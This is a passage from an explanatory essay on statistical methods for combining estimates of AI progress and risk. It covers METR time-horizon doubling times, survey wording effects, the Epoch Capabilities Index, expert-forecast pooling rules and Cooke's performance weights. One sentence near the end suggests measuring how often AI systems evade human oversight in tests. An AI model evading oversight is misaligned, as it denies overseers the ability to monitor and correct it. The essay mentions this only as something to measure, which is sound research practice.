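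Medical researchers have some data for estimating b. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* cites an analysis of 228 meta-analyses in which poor randomisation and lack of blinding were associated with effects about 10% too large on average. Judgement alone is less reliable. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, gave assessors pairs of trials that a statistical model had rated as the most and least biased of their group. The assessors called the two trials equally biased 68% of the time. When they chose one as more biased, their choice matched the model's ratings in 56% to 79% of cases, depending on the type of bias, where guessing would give 50%. The model's ratings were also uncertain, so some of the disagreement may not be due to the assessors' errors.

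The 2020 paper points out that leaving out the bias term amounts to an extremely strong opinion that the bias is zero. For AI doubling times, METR's change of task set gives a rough guide to a more plausible value. The change shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days, a shift of 0.23 on the natural-log scale, and every analyst who had relied on the old tasks would have shared that difference.

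Setting b to 0.2 widens the usual random-effects interval for the five doubling times from 3.7–7.4 months to 3.1–8.8 months. Even with unlimited sources and the same average, the interval would be no narrower than 3.5–7.7 months. However, one change of task set is weak evidence for b, and the interval is sensitive to its value. For the five sources, the interval is 3.5–7.7 months if b is 0.1 and 2.2–12 months if b is 0.4.

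## When sources measure different things

A bias term helps when sources measure the right quantity inaccurately. But accurate sources can still disagree if they measure different quantities under similar names.

### Noise, variation and different targets

If the sources' estimates would agree given unlimited data and no bias, their present disagreement is measurement error around the same true value. If the estimates would still differ, the true values differ, and how to treat the differences depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader interested in a whole range of settings can treat them as variation across that range, but a reader who needs one particular quantity can't, because some of the sources measure something else.

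The five doubling times could fit any of these descriptions. For the last row of the table, suppose A, C and E measured progress on software tasks, while B and D measured progress at operating a computer by sight.

| What the five sources measure | What their average estimates | 95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling time, with understated errors | That doubling time | 3.9 to 7.1 |
| The doubling time in five settings of one kind | The mean across such settings | 3.1 to 8.7 for the mean, 1.5 to 18 for a new setting |
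| Two different doubling times | A mixture of the two | 3.4 to 4.8 for software, 6.0 to 8.7 for computer use |

After the split, the software sources average 4.0 months and the computer-use sources 7.2. Calculating Q within each group and adding the results lowers it from 25.4 to 3.4. Noise alone would give about 3, so the stated errors were already adequate.

The overall average of 5.25 months is then 55% software and 45% computer use on the logarithmic scale, simply because the software sources hold 55% of the weight. Ten more software studies that each found 4.0 months with an error of 0.10 would lower the average to 4.2 months, even though neither doubling time had changed.

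Widening the interval does not help, because an interval describes how far an estimate may be from its target, and the target here is a mixture that nobody asked about. A reader who wants the software figure would learn more from source A's interval of 3.3 to 4.9 months than from a range of 1.5 to 18 months, even though the wider range contains both answers.

Whether differing results show variation in one quantity or measure different quantities depends on the question being asked. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Someone studying AI across all office work can treat these as variation in one quantity, but only the computer-use figure matters to someone deciding whether an AI system can operate a desktop.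 If the software horizon were two hours and the computer-use horizon two minutes, their geometric mean would be about 15 minutes, which is badly wrong for both.

The analyst should choose the grouping before looking at the estimates. Five sources can form two groups in 15 ways, and one of those groupings will often reduce Q a great deal by chance.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Some answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others answered questions about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

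| Combined forecast | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation. The occupation date should then be no later than the task date, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported a gap in the 2016 survey, where the 50% date was about 45 years away for every task and 122 years away for every occupation.

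The gap between the task and occupation forecasts must come from the questions themselves. Sampling noise can't explain it, since 1,714 people answered the task question and 774 the occupation question, and the gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Differences between the respondents can't explain it either, because the researchers assigned the questions at random. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think of obstacles. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

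Even specialists can misread the question this way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the occupation forecast "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the question's wording rules out that reading.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the two questions with equal weight and got a 50% date of 2073. Part of the change comes from using medians where the original analysis used means. The argument for pooling is that the two questions may describe one event. If so, the gap between their dates is a wording bias of unknown direction, and a date in between is a sensible guess. A single headline figure is also harder to quote selectively, and Adamczewski found that the task date had been reported far more widely than the occupation date.

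But if respondents had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. The occupation answers are also polarised, with many respondents' fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 close to zero and many others' close to one. It seems better to publish both dates with the exact wording of each question, because readers can average the dates themselves but can't recover them from 2073.

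Another wording effect is easier to treat as measurement error. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely an event was to happen by given years, and the other half when its probability would reach given levels. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 34 years away when the question fixed the years and 17 years away when it fixed the probabilities. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so at least one format distorts people's answers. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and the researchers gave them equal weight.

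Clearer definitions would not remove all the disagreement about dates. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who study the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Two meanings of an 80% time horizon

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which it reads off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon h. According to METR's formula, the 80% horizon is

h/4^(1/β),

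where β is the slope of the curve. With β at 0.6, the divisor is about 10, so an analyst who knows β can convert one horizon into the other. The two should not enter a combination as separate sources, however. METR warns that the curve has too few parameters to fit them independently, so better results on hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

"80% success" is also ambiguous, because tasks that take humans equally long can differ in difficulty for an AI system. It can mean 80% on a typical task of a given length, or 80% on average across all tasks of that length. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of attempts at a typical one-hour task, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a third of one-hour tasks are like this, a third have odds 16 times better, and a third have odds 16 times worse, the success rates are 80%, 98% and 20%, and the average is only 66%. The system would average 80% only on shorter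 tasks. If its success rate on a typical task were 50%, the average would also be 50%, because the gains on easier tasks would exactly cancel the losses on harder ones.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. It also estimated that the 80% horizon was roughly ten times longer for a typical task than for a random task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical-task horizon was 21 minutes and the random-task horizon was 0.8 minutes, a factor of 26, while METR had published about 15 minutes.

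The author initially thought that METR's figure described a typical task and so greatly overstated practical ability. A METR researcher replied that its method comes closer to measuring the random-task horizon. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, so differences in difficulty among those tasks already make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. The author accepted that METR's method does not measure the typical-task horizon, but doubted that it exactly measures the random-task one.

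A statistician who works with METR had also built a model using the random-task meaning. For recent leading systems, its 80% horizons were about twice METR's published ones, while the reanalysis's were far below METR's. The statistician suggested that the reanalysis had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. So although the definition explains the gap within the reanalysis, analysts who use the same definition can still get very different horizons.

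If the two meanings differ by a constant factor, the choice between them shifts forecast dates but not the doubling time. If the reanalysis's exponential trend holds, AI systems will reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones.

### Linking one test to another

Test developers often revise a test and keep its name. To put old and new results on one scale, an analyst can compare systems that have taken both versions. Costa did this for seven systems measured on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, by fitting

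log₂(new horizon) = a + b·log₂(old horizon).

If b is 1, the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left doubling times unchanged. Costa estimated b at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and the old doubling time of 165 days becomes 137. METR estimated 131 days from the new version, so the change of scale accounts for most of the apparent speedup.

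The evidence for this stretching is weaker than the interval suggests. METR's January table also has seven systems with horizons on both versions, and the same regression on them gives a slope of 1.26. The revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, while those of the five newer systems rose by 7% to 55%. Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope is 1.03, with an interval of about 0.6 to 1.5. When Costa dropped one system at a time, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. But if both GPT-4 versions were in that sample too, at least one of them was still raising the slope in every check. For recent systems, which matter most to a forecast, a constant factor fits about as well as stretching.

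Costa calculates that seven systems give an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Detecting a departure of 10% would take about 31 systems with a similar spread of scores. The regression also treats the old horizons as exact, although they too have wide intervals.

The choice of scale can also change the answer. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, which has different questions and answer options and requires more demanding reasoning. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 for plain percentages, 1.98 for their logarithms, and 0.98 (interval 0.79 to 1.16) for their logits, the logarithms of the odds.

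A hypothetical system that improves from 80% to 90% on an old test and from 50% to 69% on a new one gains 10 points on the first and 19 on the second, so its progress looks nearly twice as fast on the new test. But its odds of success rise by about the same factor on both, from 4 to 9 on the old test and from 1 to about 2.25 on the new one. Logits (log odds) suit scores bounded by 0% and 100%, but Costa notes that this doesn't make them the only correct choice.

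If no systems have taken both tests, the analyst can use a regression on features of the studies:

y_i = μ + γx_i + u_i + e_i.

Here x_i is 1 for sources that measure one quantity and 0 for the rest, γ is the difference between the two, u_i is any remaining variation with variance τ², and e_i is the stated error. In the split of the five doubling times, γ is 0.59, so doubling takes 1.8 times as long for computer use as for software. However, γ also includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups. If B and D also used older systems, the regression could not separate the effect of the systems from that of the tasks. Comparing the same systems on both tests avoids this problem, as does assigning the versions at random. The survey randomly assigned its question versions, so its 69-year gap can be attributed to the questions.

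### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI extends this kind of linking to dozens of tests at once. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gives each AI system a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the approach from item-response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. The predicted score of system m on benchmark b is

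1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the system's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b how sharply scores rise with capability. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an old system X has taken only test 1, a new system Z has taken only test 2, and system Y has taken both. Each test has an α of 0.1. X scores 50% on test 1 and Y scores 80%, so Y is ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 points, above X. On test 2, Y scores 20% and Z scores 50%, which puts Z another 13.9 points higher. Z is therefore 27.7 points above X. Because X and Z have no test in common, this comparison depends entirely on Y. If Y's developer had trained it on the questions in test 1, Y's inflated score would also inflate the estimated gap between X and Z.

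Real data contain many such links. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. The scores alone do not determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes are reduced to match. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

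The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit in which each score varies randomly around its predicted value and each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b. The standard deviation of a score with predicted value p is 2σ_b√(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%. A system enters the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

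The published 90% interval covers this noise and the uncertainty in the difficulties and slopes. It describes a system's position relative to the two reference systems, which have no uncertainty by construction. The error bars in the 2025 paper showed how far a value could move before the fit became 5% worse, and were not probability intervals.

As a rough example, if a benchmark has an α of 0.1 and a σ_b of 0.1, and its slope and difficulty are known exactly, a score near 50% rises by 2.5 percentage points for each ECI point, so noise of 10 percentage points gives a standard error of 4 ECI points. Near 90% the curve is flatter, and the standard error is 6.7. The fit therefore gives more weight to benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for a system, much as inverse-variance weighting does. These errors are substantial. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points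 corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon.

The interval also depends on treating the noise in different benchmarks as independent. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two similar ones would double its weight. In the rough calculation, the standard error would fall from 4 points to 2.8 without any new information. Separate benchmarks that test similar skills cause the same problem. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, so several coding tests would probably all err in the same direction for them.

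The interval also does not account for developers who optimise for the tests, or for a wrong choice of curve. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of a logistic curve determines the distances between systems. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit of progress and going from 50% to 88% is two, but other S-shaped curves can fit just as well and would space the systems differently. According to the essay, this is a minor problem for the overall trend, and a larger one is that people design benchmarks to separate the systems available at the time, so a trend in the index partly reflects their choices.

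### One index or several measures

Individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years, sometimes within months, but a single index can span many of them. It also predicts results reasonably well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit of Ho and colleagues explained 81% of the variance on average. Their capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks they could test. Forecasters who need a single rate of progress have found the index useful. In a review of its work, Epoch AI (2026) quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who used it to estimate the rate of software progress for a forecasting model.

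The case for separate measures is that some questions concern abilities that do not improve together. A highly specialised system can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. Costa identified 16 kinds of evidence, including reliability, cost, safety, human preferences and results in real workplaces, and argued against averaging them into one score. Human preferences, for example, shift with the questions users ask, and a system can become more capable without becoming safer.

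Epoch AI also publishes indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, but they only partly meet this need. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can therefore show that a system is unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

Separate measures also have drawbacks, since each has less data and advocates can quote whichever one supports their conclusion. The single index seems better for ranking systems and following broad progress on benchmarks. A direct measure is better for a particular danger or kind of work, even if its interval is wider, because the index could be a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

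Using both Ho and colleagues' capability scale and METR's time horizons is reasonable as long as the analyst does not count the same evidence twice. Ho and colleagues estimated that leading systems gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which converts to a doubling of the time horizon about every four months. But they fitted the conversion to METR's horizons, so this figure does not independently confirm METR's trend.

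## Combining experts' probabilities and dates

Experts usually give probabilities or ranges of dates instead of standard errors, and analysts have several rules for merging such forecasts. For AI, these rules often give very different answers.

### Pooling rules

Suppose expert i gives an event a probability p_i and gets a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1.

- Linear pool: the weighted average of the probabilities, Σw_i p_i. For dates, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities of arrival by each year.
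- Logarithmic pool: the weighted average of the logarithms of the probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. For dates, the analyst does the same with probability densities.
- Geometric mean of odds: the odds p_i/(1 − p_i), each raised to the power w_i and then multiplied together. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as the logarithmic pool.
- Median: the middle forecast.
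- Quantile averaging: the average of the dates at which the experts reach the same probability, such as 10%, 50% or 90%.

Suppose three experts put a risk at 1%, 10% and 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 20.3% and the median is 10%. The odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of 9.4%.

If the lowest estimate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool falls only slightly, to 20.0%, and the median stays at 10%. The geometric mean of odds falls by about half, to 4.6%. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory, but only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. One overconfident expert can shift the geometric mean substantially, and a single estimate of 0% makes it zero.

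The linear pool's 20.3% is the chance of the event if exactly one of the three experts is right and each is equally likely to be the one.

### Two forecasts of an arrival date

Suppose two experts forecast when some AI system will arrive, each with a normal distribution. One distribution is centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of 1 year, and the other is centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 5 years.

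| Forecast | Centre and standard deviation | Chance by 2031 | Chance between 2033 and 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier expert | 2029 ± 1 | 98% | under 0.1% |
| Later expert | 2040 ± 5 | 4% | 13% |
| Densities multiplied | 2029.4 ± 1.0 | 95% | under 0.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2029.4 ± 1.4 | 87% | 0.5% |
| Quantile averaging | 2034.5 ± 3 | 12% | 38% |
| Linear pool | 2034.5 ± 6.6 | 51% | 7% |

Multiplying the densities is inverse-variance weighting again, and it gives the expert with the earlier forecast 96% of the weight. The logarithmic pool has the same centre but is wider because its weights add up to 1, so two forecasts don't count as twice the evidence. If both experts gave the same forecast, the pool would return that forecast unchanged.

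Only the linear pool gets wider when the experts disagree more. If expert i's forecast has mean m_i and standard deviation s_i, and m is the pooled mean, the variance of the pool is

Σw_i s_i² + Σw_i(m_i − m)².

The first term is the experts' own uncertainty, 13 here, and the second is their disagreement, 30.25. If the later expert moved from 2040 to 2060, the linear pool would widen to a standard deviation of 15.9 years, while the other three would stay as narrow as before.

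The linear pool has two peaks, so "2034.5 ± 6.6" describes it badly. A better summary is a roughly even chance of arrival by 2031, with most of the remaining probability spread over the late 2030s and the 2040s. Quantile averaging produces a single peak between the two, and *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with a pair of normal distributions. Here it puts 38% on a three-year window to which neither expert gave more than 13%. That makes sense if the experts err in opposite directions around one date, but not if they hold rival theories and one of the theories is roughly right.

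Quantile averaging has a poor record with real experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that averaged quantiles failed a test of consistency with the outcomes at the 5% level in 18 of 33 expert studies. Others see theoretical advantages in quantile averaging, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a method between averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities. The paper treats the choice of method as something to test in each application.

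### When the linear pool is too wide

The main argument against the linear pool is that averaging calibrated forecasts can produce an uncalibrated one. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that this happens when the forecasts are different probabilities for yes-or-no events. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to dates and other quantities, and proved that the pooled forecast is too wide.

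The proof uses the probability that each expert gave to values at or below the actual outcome. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pool's probability for each question is the average of the experts' probabilities, and these averages bunch towards the middle unless the experts always agree. Outcomes therefore land in the pool's tails less often than the pool's distribution implies.

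Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent parts, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each of two experts sees a different part. Each expert's 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time, but the linear pool's 90% interval contains it 99% of the time, so it is wider than it should be. Quantile averaging is only slightly better, at 98%. An analyst who could ask the experts what they had seen could add the two parts to get the exact outcome.

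The extra width is useful when the experts are overconfident. Suppose two experts make independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 but each report a standard deviation of 1. Their 90% intervals then contain the truth only 59% of the time. Coverage rises to 88% with the linear pool and 76% with quantile averaging, but stays at 59% if the densities are multiplied. If both experts make the same error, the linear pool's coverage is also 59%. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) also warns about overconfident experts who resemble each other.

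Experts often need help with calibration. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examined 516 experts who had given ranges for quantities in their own fields. Only 133 passed a test of calibration at the 5% level.

### Pushing the average toward 0 or 1

Averaging forecasters' probabilities for a single event can give too cautious a forecast if the forecasters have different information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips that both came up heads, it should be 3/4, but any average of their forecasts is still 2/3.

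Moving an average away from the middle in this way is called extremizing. Satopää and colleagues proposed a simple formula for it in 2014, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) compares with other methods. For k forecasts, it is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = (a/k) Σ ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)),

where P is the combined probability. Setting a to 1 gives the geometric mean of odds, and a larger a pushes the result away from 50%. The coin example needs an a of 1.58.

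Extremizing has improved forecasts in practice, but the right amount depends on why forecasters disagree. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) attributes their differences to the information they have and how they use it, whereas ordinary averaging treats them as noise to cancel out. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from widely different sources need heavy extremizing, while those of close collaborators need little. The average forecast of a team of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, often needs little or none, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015).

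Extremizing also requires a starting point. The formula pushes probabilities away from 50%, which suits the coin but may be wrong for a rare catastrophe. Suppose two experts start at 1%, and separate, independent evidence moves each of them to 10%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 11, so the combined evidence should multiply them by 121 and raise the probability to 55%. The formula with an a of 1.25 would instead lower the experts' average from 10% to 6%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends including the starting probability in the calculation, but experts on AI risk disagree about what it should be.

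The opposing arguments therefore apply to different situations:

| Situation | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Rival models, of which one is roughly right | Linear pool |
| Overconfident experts with largely separate errors | Linear pool |
| Calibrated experts with different information and an agreed starting probability | Logarithmic pool, pushed away from the starting probability |
| Calibrated experts with nearly the same information | Any average, without extremizing |
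| Independent measurements of one date, with complete stated errors | Multiplied densities |

Forecasters of AI progress mostly study the same public evidence and have no long record of calibration. Both are reasons to combine their forecasts with a linear pool or a median rather than by extremizing.

### Cooke's weights

Equal weights, the usual default, require no data on the experts but give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Subjective weights let an analyst favour experts who seem more reliable, which brings in the analyst's own biases. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by their performance on a test.

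The experts first answer test questions from their own field, whose answers they do not know but the analyst does or soon will. For each question they usually give three values, which they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N questions, nominal shares q_j and observed shares r_j, the method calculates

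T = 2N Σ r_j ln(r_j/q_j).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, using a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. With 20 questions and misses spread evenly on both sides, the scores are as follows:

| True values inside the 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
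| 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

An information score then measures how concentrated the expert's answers are, compared with an even spread over a range wide enough for everyone's answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the expert's weight as the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions, and uses the weights in a linear pool.

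This corrects the main flaw of inverse-variance weighting, because narrow ranges increase an expert's weight only if the expert's ranges usually contain the true value. In most of the studies that Cooke and colleagues examined, the best and worst experts' calibration scores differed by a factor of at least 10,000, far too much for narrower ranges to offset. Among reasonably calibrated experts, however, narrower ranges can offset the difference. The expert with 16 hits needs an information score 1.6 times as high to match the one with 18.

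#### Does it beat equal weights?

Researchers test the method by calculating weights from about 80% of the test questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues, who included later studies, found the same in 42 of 49. But these comparisons scored forecasts by the product of calibration and information, which the method also uses to weight experts. Equal weights had better calibration, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights scored higher overall because their forecasts were narrower.

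*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of disease, found the same trade-off and notes that the least accurate experts typically give the narrowest ranges. Someone mainly worried about false confidence could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights. Performance weights look better for point forecasts. Errors were 58% lower with the median of the performance-weighted pool than with the average of the experts' medians, and 29% lower with the median of an equally weighted pool. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, reported the same ranking with 530 experts.

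Critics doubt that a few test questions can identify the best experts, and many of the studies used about ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In one study of melting ice sheets, the weights of seven experts varied between 0 and 1 depending on which 13 of the 16 questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues reply that experts do differ consistently. When they shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels usually had lower average calibration than the real ones, far more often than chance would explain.

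Related questions weaken the test further. Calleo notes that if one surprise affects several answers, a calibrated expert can miss them all and lose nearly all their weight. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

### Test questions for AI risk

No expert has a record of forecasting human extinction, so any test must use nearer events. Benchmark scores, the computing power of the largest training runs and AI companies' revenue all have answers within a year or so. Some people have already answered questions of both kinds. Epoch AI analysed a survey whose respondents forecast several benchmark scores for 2025, and three-quarters of them also gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

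The answers to such questions tend to be correlated, since faster progress raises most of them. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, a set of any size is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions. Asking about different subjects and periods would help reduce the correlation.

Finding relevant questions is harder, because questions that both sides of a dispute answer the same way can't show which side deserves more weight. Two people can agree on how fast AI will improve and disagree about whether humans could control it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear, biological and other dangers, found this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* links to the results, and a comment on the page quotes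 the finding that those most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

Better questions would cover events that the two sides predict differently, such as how often AI systems evade human oversight in tests, how serious reported incidents become, and whether a given safeguard survives a year of attacks. Even these would test only part of an extinction forecast. Also, Cooke's score measures how well people set ranges for quantities, which may not be a good guide to how well they judge one very unusual event.

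The tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. But predicting other participants' forecasts depends on knowing the panel, and a well-informed minority may not be good at it. Forecasts of opinion are also easy to mistake for forecasts of events. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute reworded a result from a later expert panel after readers objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario best matched events, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

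Analysts can write as many test questions as they like for panels of AI models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that Cooke's weights gave such panels the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, and that their advantage was clearest when some models were unreliable. This supports using the method when past questions resemble new ones, which is the hardest condition to meet for questions about extinction.

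### Choices in the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, run by Grace and colleagues, use an equally weighted linear pool. Respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski tried other ways of combining the 2023 answers.

Averaging dates directly failed. The median respondent said it would take 70 years to reach a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because many fitted probabilities were practically 0 or 1. Capping the extreme probabilities avoids this, but the result then depends on the cap. Capping at 10% and 90% gave roughly the same result as the linear pool, so the linear pool in effect ignores how far beyond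 those limits the confident respondents went.

That left the median, which gives the same answer whether the analyst applies it to years or to probabilities. It always gave a more concentrated forecast than the linear pool. With the linear pool, the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance were 2031 and 2110 for the question about every task, and 2051 and 2843 for the question about every occupation. Adamczewski's median of both sets of answers gave 2048 and 2103. This range was narrower than the linear pool's range for either question, even though the two questions had very different answers, because a median ignores how far outlying answers are from the middle. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement.

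The choice of curve mattered much less. Curves that matched every answer exactly gave nearly the same pooled dates as the fitted curves, even though some of the fits were poor. In one case, the fitted curve gave 99.98% where the respondent had answered 90%.

Adamczewski was far more confident about showing how much respondents disagreed. The middle half of them gave a chance between 1% and 60% that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048. Earlier charts had shown a 95% confidence interval for the average curve. That interval is narrow because there were thousands of respondents, and readers could easily mistake its narrowness for agreement. Some of the spread in answers comes from the differences in question wording described earlier.

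### Epoch AI's review of timelines

Epoch AI combined forecasts of "transformative" or general AI using subjective weights from eight staff members. The forecasts were made around 2022, and experts have since predicted much earlier dates. Epoch AI pooled five formal models separately from five forecasts based on judgement.

| Combined forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
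| Models, linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |
| Judgements, geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Epoch AI deliberately used different rules for the models and the people. It treated the models as rival sets of assumptions and each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions were right, which leads to a linear pool. The people had already weighed many kinds of evidence, so Epoch AI combined their forecasts with a method that has a good record in forecasting. The gap between the rows comes mainly from the forecasts themselves, but it is hard to say exactly how much the rules contribute.

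The result depended heavily on the staff's weights. The model with the most weight, Cotra's "biological anchors", estimates when computers could match the computing power that nature needed to produce intelligence. It gave a 47% chance by 2050. A model based mainly on how long researchers had tried without success gave 11%. One staff member assigned Cotra's model 83% of the weight, and another assigned it 14%. Averaging the published probabilities directly would give 41% with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's.

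Epoch AI found that its results depended even more on the pooling rule than on the weights. One model had only 3% of the weight but a median date after the year 3000. In an average of median dates, that model would make the result at least 28 years later than if its weight went to biological anchors. In the linear pool, it can lower the chance of arrival by any given year, but by at most 3 percentage points.

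Both pools rest on questionable assumptions. The weights on the models add up to 1, which gives no probability to all of them being wrong. The judgements also overlap, which is a good reason not to extremize them. Cotra's personal forecast grew out of her model, and staff who trusted one tended to trust the other.

The merits of different expert groups do not determine how much weight each should get, either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups, whose dates for a 25% chance of general AI ranged from 2026 to 2047. The leaders of AI companies, who gave the earliest date, know the newest systems best but have a commercial interest in optimism. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave the latest, had strong records but little knowledge of AI. The average of the five dates is 2032 and the median is 2029, although the groups used different definitions and answered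 in different years.

### A split panel on AI risk

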